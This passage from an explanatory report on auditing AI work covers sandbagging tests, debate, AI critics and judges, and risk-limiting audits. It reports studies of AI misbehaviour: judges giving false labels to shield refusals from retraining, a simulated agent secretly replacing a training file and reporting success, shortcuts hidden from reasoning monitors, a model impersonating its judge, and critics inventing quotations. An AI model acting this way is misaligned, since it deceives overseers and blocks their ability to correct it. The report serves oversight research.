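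These results come from one team of auditors, and both sandbaggers in the main game were versions of the same Llama model. The results show that skilled auditors with good access can fail, but they are too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

### Recovering an ability without proving concealment

Training on a correct answer recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers, but it was less useful for identifying them, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. A rise in score therefore shows only that the first score understated the model's ability, not that the model was sandbagging.

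This may be enough for a decision about safety. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do, and a score obtained after training is a better guide to that, whatever caused the earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a precaution while research on detection continues. A non-expert relying on the audit can ask whether the testers did this training and how much the scores rose.

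The remedy works only with permission to train the model and at least one answer known to be correct. Safety audits are often open-ended work, like research, and may have no agreed correct answer to train on. Training on related tasks with known answers may not carry over, as Oak showed. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own may also respond less well to the remedy than one that researchers trained to underperform unless given a password.

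### AI judges that changed their verdicts

An AI auditor can be tested in a similar way, by keeping the evidence the same and changing the consequences of its verdict. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 simulated transcripts in which a Claude model refused an operator's instruction concerning political surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI models. Other AI models acted as judges and had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". Because the Claude model had refused every instruction, the correct label was always "non-compliant".

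In the standard version, the researchers told each judge that its developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed version, they said the developer would use the transcripts labelled "compliant" for this instead. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the wrong label, out of 90 attempts in each version.

| Version | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
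|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with the option of declining to label | 4.4% | 16.7% |

Both judges usually labelled refusals correctly when doing so would not discourage future refusals, so an inability to recognise refusals cannot explain most of the errors in the standard version. In one case, Mythos Preview reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered how the label would be used, and answered "compliant".

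Some of the errors have a more innocent explanation. Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the researchers mentioned no consequence. In the cases Lynch and colleagues inspected, judges had typically counted obeying a higher-level instruction or safety rule as compliance. The stricter definition ruled out this reading, but Mythos Preview then gave no usable label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it refused. It labelled about 18% correctly, compared with 92.2% for Opus 4.8.

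An open refusal is much less harmful than a false label, because whoever runs the audit knows that a result is missing. The Claude judges declined most of the time when they were given an explicit option to do so. Some still gave false labels, up to 26.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the standard version, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison does not show that other models would be reliable on other subjects.

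The same thing happened when an auditing agent ran a whole simulated audit and added a label to its report. In the standard version, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. In the reversed version, none of the 30 audits had a wrong label. One of Opus 4.6's reports accurately described how the audited model had refused to run an experiment, then labelled the model compliant. A manager who saw only a table of labels would have missed this contradiction, though anyone who read the report could have spotted it.

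Lynch and colleagues consider many of the refusals morally understandable, and the judges were apparently trying to preserve them. The labels are still unusable, because an organisation that asks how often its models disobey needs the true number even if it approves of the disobedience.

### Tests of Gemini models

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge in the standard version, but it secretly interfered with its work in 11 of 20 runs of another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. In that simulation, it played a research agent at an AI company and had to run a training job it had objected to. In one run, it replaced a file so that the training would not have the intended effect, then reported that the job had finished without errors. The 11 other models acted covertly in only one of their 220 combined runs.

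The project lead in that simulation uncovered the interference by asking whether the job had used the approved file and whether the summary had left out any changes. The model admitted that it had replaced the file and tried to hide the replacement. The lead could ask these questions without reading any code, but a model willing to lie outright would have answered them differently.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but did try to game its grading in rare cases during training. The monitoring result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer, and its value depends on how often such tests catch a model that does sabotage monitoring. Running the same tests on a model known to do so would help estimate this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's record is also a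 reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in one role will behave well in another.

### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can look there for signs of sandbagging. This often works for other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that reading a model's reasoning can expose far more cheating on coding tasks than looking only at its actions and output. The model that reads the reasoning can be weaker than the one it monitors.

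A finding by Google shows why a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it looks clean than when it admits to a shortcut. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

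If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would report a larger one, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning remained worthwhile.

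Such accidents have also happened with released models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the system that scored Claude Mythos during training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure does not prove that the models learned to hide anything, but outsiders who read their reasoning need to know about the error and could not detect it from the reasoning itself.

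Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. The experiment with reversed consequences avoids much of this problem because it compares the judges' labels rather than relying on what they wrote about their motives.

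### Whether sandbagging happens outside tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a model deliberately underperforming in ordinary use. The models that sandbagged in the institute's game had special training, and Lynch and colleagues stress that their cases are simulations. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises another AI Security Institute report, which found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to. This finding shows that models have the ability, but not that they use it unprompted.

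The lack of known cases is only modest reassurance, because deliberately poor work would normally pass for an honest failure. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought a model without special training would probably leave signs of sandbagging at least some of the time, but they would not give a firm assurance. They were writing about models considerably less capable than today's.

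## Debate between AIs as help for a judge without expertise

The auditors who looked for sandbagging misjudged most of the models, even though they could inspect the models' internal workings. A reader without expertise can check much less. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help such a reader, or a weaker AI system, judge the work of a more capable one. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, each attacks the weakest step in the other's case, and a judge who could not have answered the question alone decides who is right. In experiments, debate has helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results in other settings are mixed.

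### From a whole ledger to one record

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would use the verdicts to train the systems, hoping they learn to give answers that survive an attack. After training, a user could take a system's answer without holding a debate.

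Suppose an AI-written audit concludes that a manager approved every payment above a company's $10,000 limit before the money left. There are 4,096 such payments, and the owner does not know the accounting system. A debate might go as follows:

1. System A defends the audit's conclusion.
2. System B objects that nobody approved payment 2,731 in time.
3. A replies that a manager did approve it, and produces the signed form.
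4. B points out that the manager signed on 5 March and the bank sent the money on 3 March.
5. The owner opens the form and the bank statement and compares the two dates.

The owner has settled a claim about 4,096 payments by reading one payment's record. If the dates are the other way round, B's objection fails.

One counterexample is enough here because the claim is about every payment. A claim about a total takes more rounds. Suppose A says exactly 12 payments lacked approval. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for counting prime numbers that would also work for this. A states how many unapproved payments are in each half of the ledger, B picks a half where the count is wrong, and A divides that half and gives new counts. After 12 divisions, only one payment remains. The owner has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then read a single record.

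The debate works only if the owner can trust the records. It is also less informative when B finds nothing, because B may have missed a late approval. Both systems may also miss the same error. If they work from the same ledger, neither may notice a payment that somebody left out, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. A list of payments from the bank would help more than another round of argument.

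Some disputes also cannot be settled by a fact the owner can look up. If the manager had replied "fine by me" to an email, the owner would have to decide whether that counts as approval. The company's rules may not cover it, and two sensible people could disagree.

### Why finding a flaw must be easier than hiding one

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone with limited time can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If an AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check (the class NP). With a long enough debate between perfect debaters, the judge can in principle settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. One such question is who wins a long board game if both sides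 play perfectly. For example, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have played on from it.

The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. Whether debate works with real debaters and judges depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In an audit, finding a flaw and showing it to the judge must be easier than hiding it. This is true of payment 2,731, where two dates settle the matter, but it may not be true of a long argument that a model is safe, if one of a hundred plausible steps is wrong and the honest debater cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and theorists have proposed more complex forms of debate to reduce it.

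In the original experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Judges who could not read the story

The first tests of debate with written arguments and human judges found no significant benefit. The judges could look at a story only briefly before reading one or two rounds of argument about it. Later researchers hid the story completely, let the debate continue until the judge was ready to decide, and allowed the judge to ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that these researchers attributed their better results to those changes.

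Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The questions were about science-fiction stories, so judges could not rely on what they already knew. Debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer out of two.

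| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts after a session with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. When judges of human debates were wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after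 one round, before either side could answer the other.

To test whether skilled debaters can talk a judge into a wrong answer, Khan and colleagues generated several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than the other. With a single adviser, more persuasion made the judges less accurate.

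These results apply best to disputes that a quotation can settle, because the debaters had a text containing the answer and the judge could trust the quotations from it. The owner in the payments example is in a similar position, but no document contains the answer to whether a new AI model is safe. The debaters in these studies also had more information than the judge, but not necessarily better reasoning.

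### Judges who start with an opinion

Michael's judges began with no view about the stories, whereas people who read an audit usually expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI model was correct most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and could ask the model about them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

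Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 69% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, because participants who had read them were less inclined to adopt its answer. This makes the method more useful for an unreliable AI system than for one that seldom errs. The debate was very short, since the two sides never replied to each other.

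In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Looking for evidence is therefore not enough to catch errors if people mainly notice what supports the answer they already have.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which had 507 human judges. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and wrote a true and a false statement about ten aspects of each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three short rounds.

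| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individuals who questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups that voted after reading a debate, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges who read a debate had started below 50%, which left them more room to improve. There were only about 90 of them, so their final score of 57.6% was not clearly better than guessing. The difference between their final score and that of the judges with a single adviser could also be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can change the minds of judges who are wrong, but weak evidence that it makes a lay judge reliable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a benefit for claims about COVID-19, which people judged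 without seeing the scientific articles behind the arguments.

Voting gave the best results in Carro's experiment. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before groups talked the question over and 62% afterward. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than it had been in the experiment with programmers. Among judges who had read a debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of the verdicts were that confident.

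### Critics that find flaws and invent them

A simpler arrangement leaves out the second answer. One AI system proposes a solution, another, the critic, points out flaws, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. In the experiment with the gym's billing program, for example, a critic could have told participants to try a refund.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges with and without a critic on programming problems and visual puzzles. They used five pairs of models, each with a judge weaker than the model it judged. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

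The successful pairs met two conditions that the others did not: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions before relying on a critic. It could also save money by asking for a single critique, which gave nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of reply made no measurable difference.

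Critics can also invent flaws. Elasky and colleagues mention earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find errors in summaries and code but sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Training can make this worse, because rewarding a critic for convincing the judge can also reward it for attacking correct work.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

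When a critic trained alongside it, the model did not develop these tricks, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers known to be correct. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near the peak with a critic, while it fell without one. That matters more, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

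The critic did not become honest, though. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, so by late in training it rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the judge's weakness.

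The critic also needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but can leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A program can expose an invented quotation by searching for it in the original, as Khan's quotation tool did, but this doesn't work for an invented weakness in an argument. Mathematics also has definite answers, so the method may do less well on audits that require judgement.

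### Combining answers to smaller questions

An audit report usually makes many claims, and a debate follows only one line of dispute at a time. Task decomposition divides a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer, then combines the answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition and compares it to how a debate eventually reaches a claim that is easy to verify.

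The answers are hard to combine when they are uncertain. Suppose an audit's conclusion holds only if ten smaller claims are all true, and a judge thinks each is 90% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they all depend on one fact, such as whether the ledger is complete, and are otherwise certain, the chance is 90%. A judge who sees only the ten separate probabilities cannot tell which figure is closer. No protocol yet appears to combine correlated probabilities well.

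Asking the debaters how sure they are does not solve the problem. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes models being overconfident even when they debate copies of themselves, where each side's chance of winning should be 50%. If both sides say 75%, at least one must be overconfident.

### Experts who can only rule things out

Some questions cross several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes that each expert judge only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Similarly, after a payment system fails, network engineers may only be able to show that the network did not cause the failure.

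Enough of these partial answers can reveal how often an AI system is right. Suppose each question has *K* options, with a different expert responsible for each option. For every question, the organisers pick an expert at random and ask whether that expert's option is correct. If the expert says no, the organisers record whether the AI system chose that option.

A correct AI answer never matches an option that an expert has rightly ruled out. A wrong one matches it with a probability of 1/(*K* − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If *q* is the share of questions on which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

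(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and a *q* of 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The raw figure of 90% would have been much too high, because a wrong answer usually goes undetected when an expert has ruled out only one option.

Ruling out an option provides weaker evidence than giving the full answer, so organisers need more of it. At an accuracy of 70% with four options, they need nearly four such judgments to estimate accuracy as precisely as they could from one full answer. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, they need 71. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, the method estimated an AI model's accuracy at 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

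Expert mistakes also have a larger effect. In the four-option example, if 2% of the options that experts rule out are actually correct, the estimate falls from 70% to about 66%. Yin and colleagues generated the experts' replies from known answers, so they did not measure how often real experts make such mistakes.

The method estimates how often a system is right, so it can help a company choose an AI auditor but cannot confirm that a particular report is correct. It also needs a complete list of possible answers. If the true cause of the payment failure is not on the list, every engineer may correctly rule out their own part and the cause will remain unknown.

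### Replacing the human judge with a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model instead. In Carro's experiment, debate helped human judges more consistently than it helped AI judges. When the AI judges had no instructions to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Although debate improved the human judges' answers, their accuracy was 58%, far below that of GPT-5.2 and of Claude Sonnet 4 after its decline, so a reader who wanted the right answer would have done better to ask GPT-5.2.

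AI judges can do much worse on other tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined AI agents that handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The agents could change the company's database, for example by cancelling a booking, but the company's policy forbade some changes. Two people labelled 120 conversations. They found a forbidden change in 11 and judged 55 correct in every respect. The table shows how AI judges from OpenAI assessed both groups when given the full conversations.

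| Judge | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule, no AI | 0 | 2 |

The weaker judges passed nearly all the forbidden changes, even when they had the policy. In one case, the judge passed a conversation that ended politely after the agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also failed 73% of the correct conversations. An organisation that used it would have to send most of its correct conversations to a person for review.

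A manager who tested the judge by running it again would have found it very dependable, although its verdicts were often wrong. Across all 2,160 conversations in the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key only 56.2% of the time.

The exact rates are uncertain because the experiment included only 11 forbidden changes, and newer models may do better. No critic or opposing debater took part, so the experiment shows the risk of an AI judge working alone, not a failure of debate. A critic that pointed to the relevant clause of the policy might have helped, but Im did not test this.

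Other studies found that AI judges tend to accept flawed work too often. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions that reach the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut, and found that judges miss the shortcut when the problem is beyond their own ability. That is when a person without expertise most needs help. Results also depend on the choice of judge, since on the same 300 solutions Claude and Gemini each flagged about 26% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

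A jury of several AI judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev had been confidently wrong. Their median verdict was the same wrong answer as Jev's in 82 of them. Some of the reference answers may be mistaken, which would exaggerate the overlap. But the juries were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

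Carro's panels suggest that mixing models can make a panel of judges more accurate. The researchers instructed some judges in each panel to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% when seven judges, drawn from several models and given different personas, discussed a debate. It did not rise when the judges were seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while in mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often.

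The simple rule in Im's experiment caught all 11 forbidden changes by comparing whether the request should have changed the database with whether the database did change. Somebody had to decide in advance, for every task, whether a change should occur. The rule also could not check whether a permitted change was the right one. The people who labelled the conversations found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule caught 24 of them. Most of the cases it missed were expected changes with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

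People found some of these questions hard too. At first, the two labellers agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether an agent had followed the policy. After they met to clarify the criterion and judged the conversations again, their agreement rose to 74%.

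## Spot checks, from election audits to AI reports

A spot check is a close examination of a sample, used to judge the whole. Spot checks work very well in elections. People almost always agree on what a marked paper ballot says, so ordinary citizens can check a vote-counting machine by reading a small sample of the ballots, without knowing anything about the machine's software. Spot checks give weaker results when the items are statements in an AI-written report, because judgments about text can be harder to agree on. The two people who labelled customer-service conversations for Im still disagreed about a quarter of them after discussing what the policy meant.

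### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit tests whether the candidate the machines declared the winner really won. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain how to run one in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. The method needs a paper record of each vote that the voter marked or could check. It also needs a manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each box, which lets auditors give every ballot its own number.

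Auditors choose the ballots at random and in public. *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) reports, for example, that Pennsylvania officials rolled ten-sided dice in 2022 to produce a 20-digit number. A published program turns such a number into a list of ballots or batches to examine, and anyone can run it to confirm the list. Nobody knows the number beforehand, so nobody can predict which ballots the auditors will read.

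The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count if the reported winner lost. With a risk limit of 10%, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result. It cannot overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can change the outcome. Auditors keep reading ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough to meet the risk limit, or until they have counted them all.

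The most efficient version compares each sampled ballot with the machine's own record of that ballot. Let *m* be the winner's margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. At a risk limit of 10%, if the auditors find no misread ballots, they can stop once the sample size *n* satisfies

*n* ≥ 4.8/*m*.

A margin of 10% therefore requires 4.8/0.10, or 48 ballots, and a margin of 1% requires 4.8/0.01, or 480.

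Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives a loser's vote to the winner. To create a false lead of 10%, the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that 48 random ballots include no misread ones is then at most 0.95⁴⁸, or 8.5%, which is below the risk limit. For a 1% margin, at least 0.5% of the ballots must have been misread, and the chance that 480 random ballots include none of them is at most 9.0%.

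If the auditors find a ballot that was misread in the winner's favour, they have to read more ballots. The table shows the sample sizes from Lindeman and Stark's full formula.

| Margin | No misread ballots | Machine gave the winner one vote too many | Machine gave one loser's vote to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 62 | 118 |
| 5% | 96 | 124 | 236 |
| 1% | 480 | 620 | 1,180 |

The number of ballots auditors need to read hardly depends on how many were cast. In 2008, Barack Obama won 61.1% of the 13.7 million presidential ballots cast in California. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win by reading about 97 ballots, even with a simpler method that does not use the machine's record of each ballot.

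They also describe a real audit in Merced County, California, in 2011. The mayoral candidates were 2.7% apart, and voters had cast 7,120 ballots. The county's machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote separate software to read images of the ballots. His totals gave the same winners, and he published his reading of every ballot before any were drawn for checking. The four people present each supplied two digits of the random number used for the draw. They read 198 ballots, and all of them matched his readings, so the audit ended.

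### Why ordinary people can do the checking

The method works because anyone can read a ballot, and the ballot does not depend on the machine that counted it. In Georgia in 2024, scanners counted votes from QR codes, which people cannot read, but the ballots also listed each voter's choices in words. According to AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, election workers auditing the results counted votes from the words. If faulty software had misread the codes, their count would have revealed the error.

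But a machine had printed the text too, so it was independent evidence only to the extent that voters had looked at it. Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark by hand. They also want a separate check that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the election, and warn that without one the audit "might be mere theater".

Georgia ran its largest risk-limiting audit after the election of 3 November 2026. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that state employees rolled the dice on 12 November. Workers examined 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the reported results, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

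Texas began its first mandatory audit the same month, and some critics rejected sampling altogether. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes, according to Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. This objection is weak because the winner of the Senate race led by 12 percentage points, and at that margin about 40 matching ballots would satisfy a 10% risk limit. Logan also wanted officials to check voters' citizenship and addresses, which neither this kind of audit nor the full count of paper ballots she asked for would do.

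### From ballots to statements

Suppose an AI system examines a company's contracts and writes a report of 5,000 statements, each linked to a contract. A reader could draw some statements at random and compare each with its contract, but may check a wrong statement and miss the error. The sample size needed therefore depends on both the share *p* of statements that are wrong and the reader's sensitivity *s*, the probability of noticing the error when checking a wrong statement.

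Each statement in the sample has a chance *ps* of being both wrong and recognised. The chance that *n* statements reveal no error is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this must equal 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *ps*).

If 2% of the statements are wrong, the results are as follows.

| Checker's sensitivity | Statements needed | Chance that 149 statements reveal an error |
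|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 95% |
| 44% | 339 | 73% |
| 16.7% | 896 | 39% |

The two lower sensitivities come from different tasks. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), experts caught planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos 44% of the time. Beginners in the programming experiment fixed 16.7% of silent defects. These figures illustrate how much sensitivity matters, but do not predict how well anyone would check a set of contracts.

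A checker who assumes they catch every error will stop after 149 clean statements. If they actually catch only 16.7% of errors, a report with 100 wrong statements will pass 61% of the time. Even if they do catch every error, 149 clean statements are evidence only that fewer than about 2% are wrong, which still allows nearly 100 errors among the report's 5,000 statements.

A short report needs a somewhat smaller sample, because each statement checked is a larger share of the whole. If four of 200 statements are wrong, a checker who never misses an error has to read 105, so it is probably worth reading the rest.

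False alarms add to the work. The experts in the teaching-video study also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a checker with the same error rates read 339 statements, about seven of them wrong, they would flag about three of the wrong ones and 33 correct ones. Somebody would then have to sort the real errors from the false alarms. Election workers can settle a doubtful ballot by looking at it again, but checking a disputed reading of a contract may require a lawyer.

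The next step after a check finds errors is also less clear for an AI report. Election officials can always do a full hand count. The equivalent for an AI report is to have an expert repeat the whole audit, but the company may have used AI because it had no such expert.

Checking everything sometimes takes less time overall than sampling, once the time lost to missed errors is counted. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked company statements of nine lines each. The reviewer's instructions set the time to check a line at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error it looks at, which was true in that experiment but not for the people in the studies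 above.

### Rare findings that decide the outcome

Unlike a few misread ballots in an election, a single finding can change the result of a safety audit. In Anthropic's auditing game, the auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a few of these could have been enough to identify a saboteur. Suppose five are damning. A random sample of 50 has only about an 11% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance of finding one, somebody would have to read 946 transcripts, or 45% of the total, and recognise the evidence on sight.

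The practical alternative is to read the worst transcripts first, as Bowman did in the game. This works only if the AI system that scored the transcripts gave the damning ones high scores. If it does not detect some kind of sabotage, it may give all five a low score, and the reader will never reach them.

Checking a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts offers some protection. If a perfect reader reads the 50 worst transcripts and then finds nothing damning in a random 149 of the other 2,050, probably fewer than about 2% of those 2,050 are damning. This check would reveal a scoring system that misses many damning transcripts, but it would probably not reveal one that misses five, because 2% of 2,050 is 41.

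*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. In one version, staff reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged. In the other, they also carried out ordinary reviews, which could catch errors in unflagged cases. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached a target for reducing errors with AI-only review, and 27 did with both kinds of review. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Adding ordinary reviews therefore made the result less dependent on the AI, though these figures reflect the simulation's assumptions.

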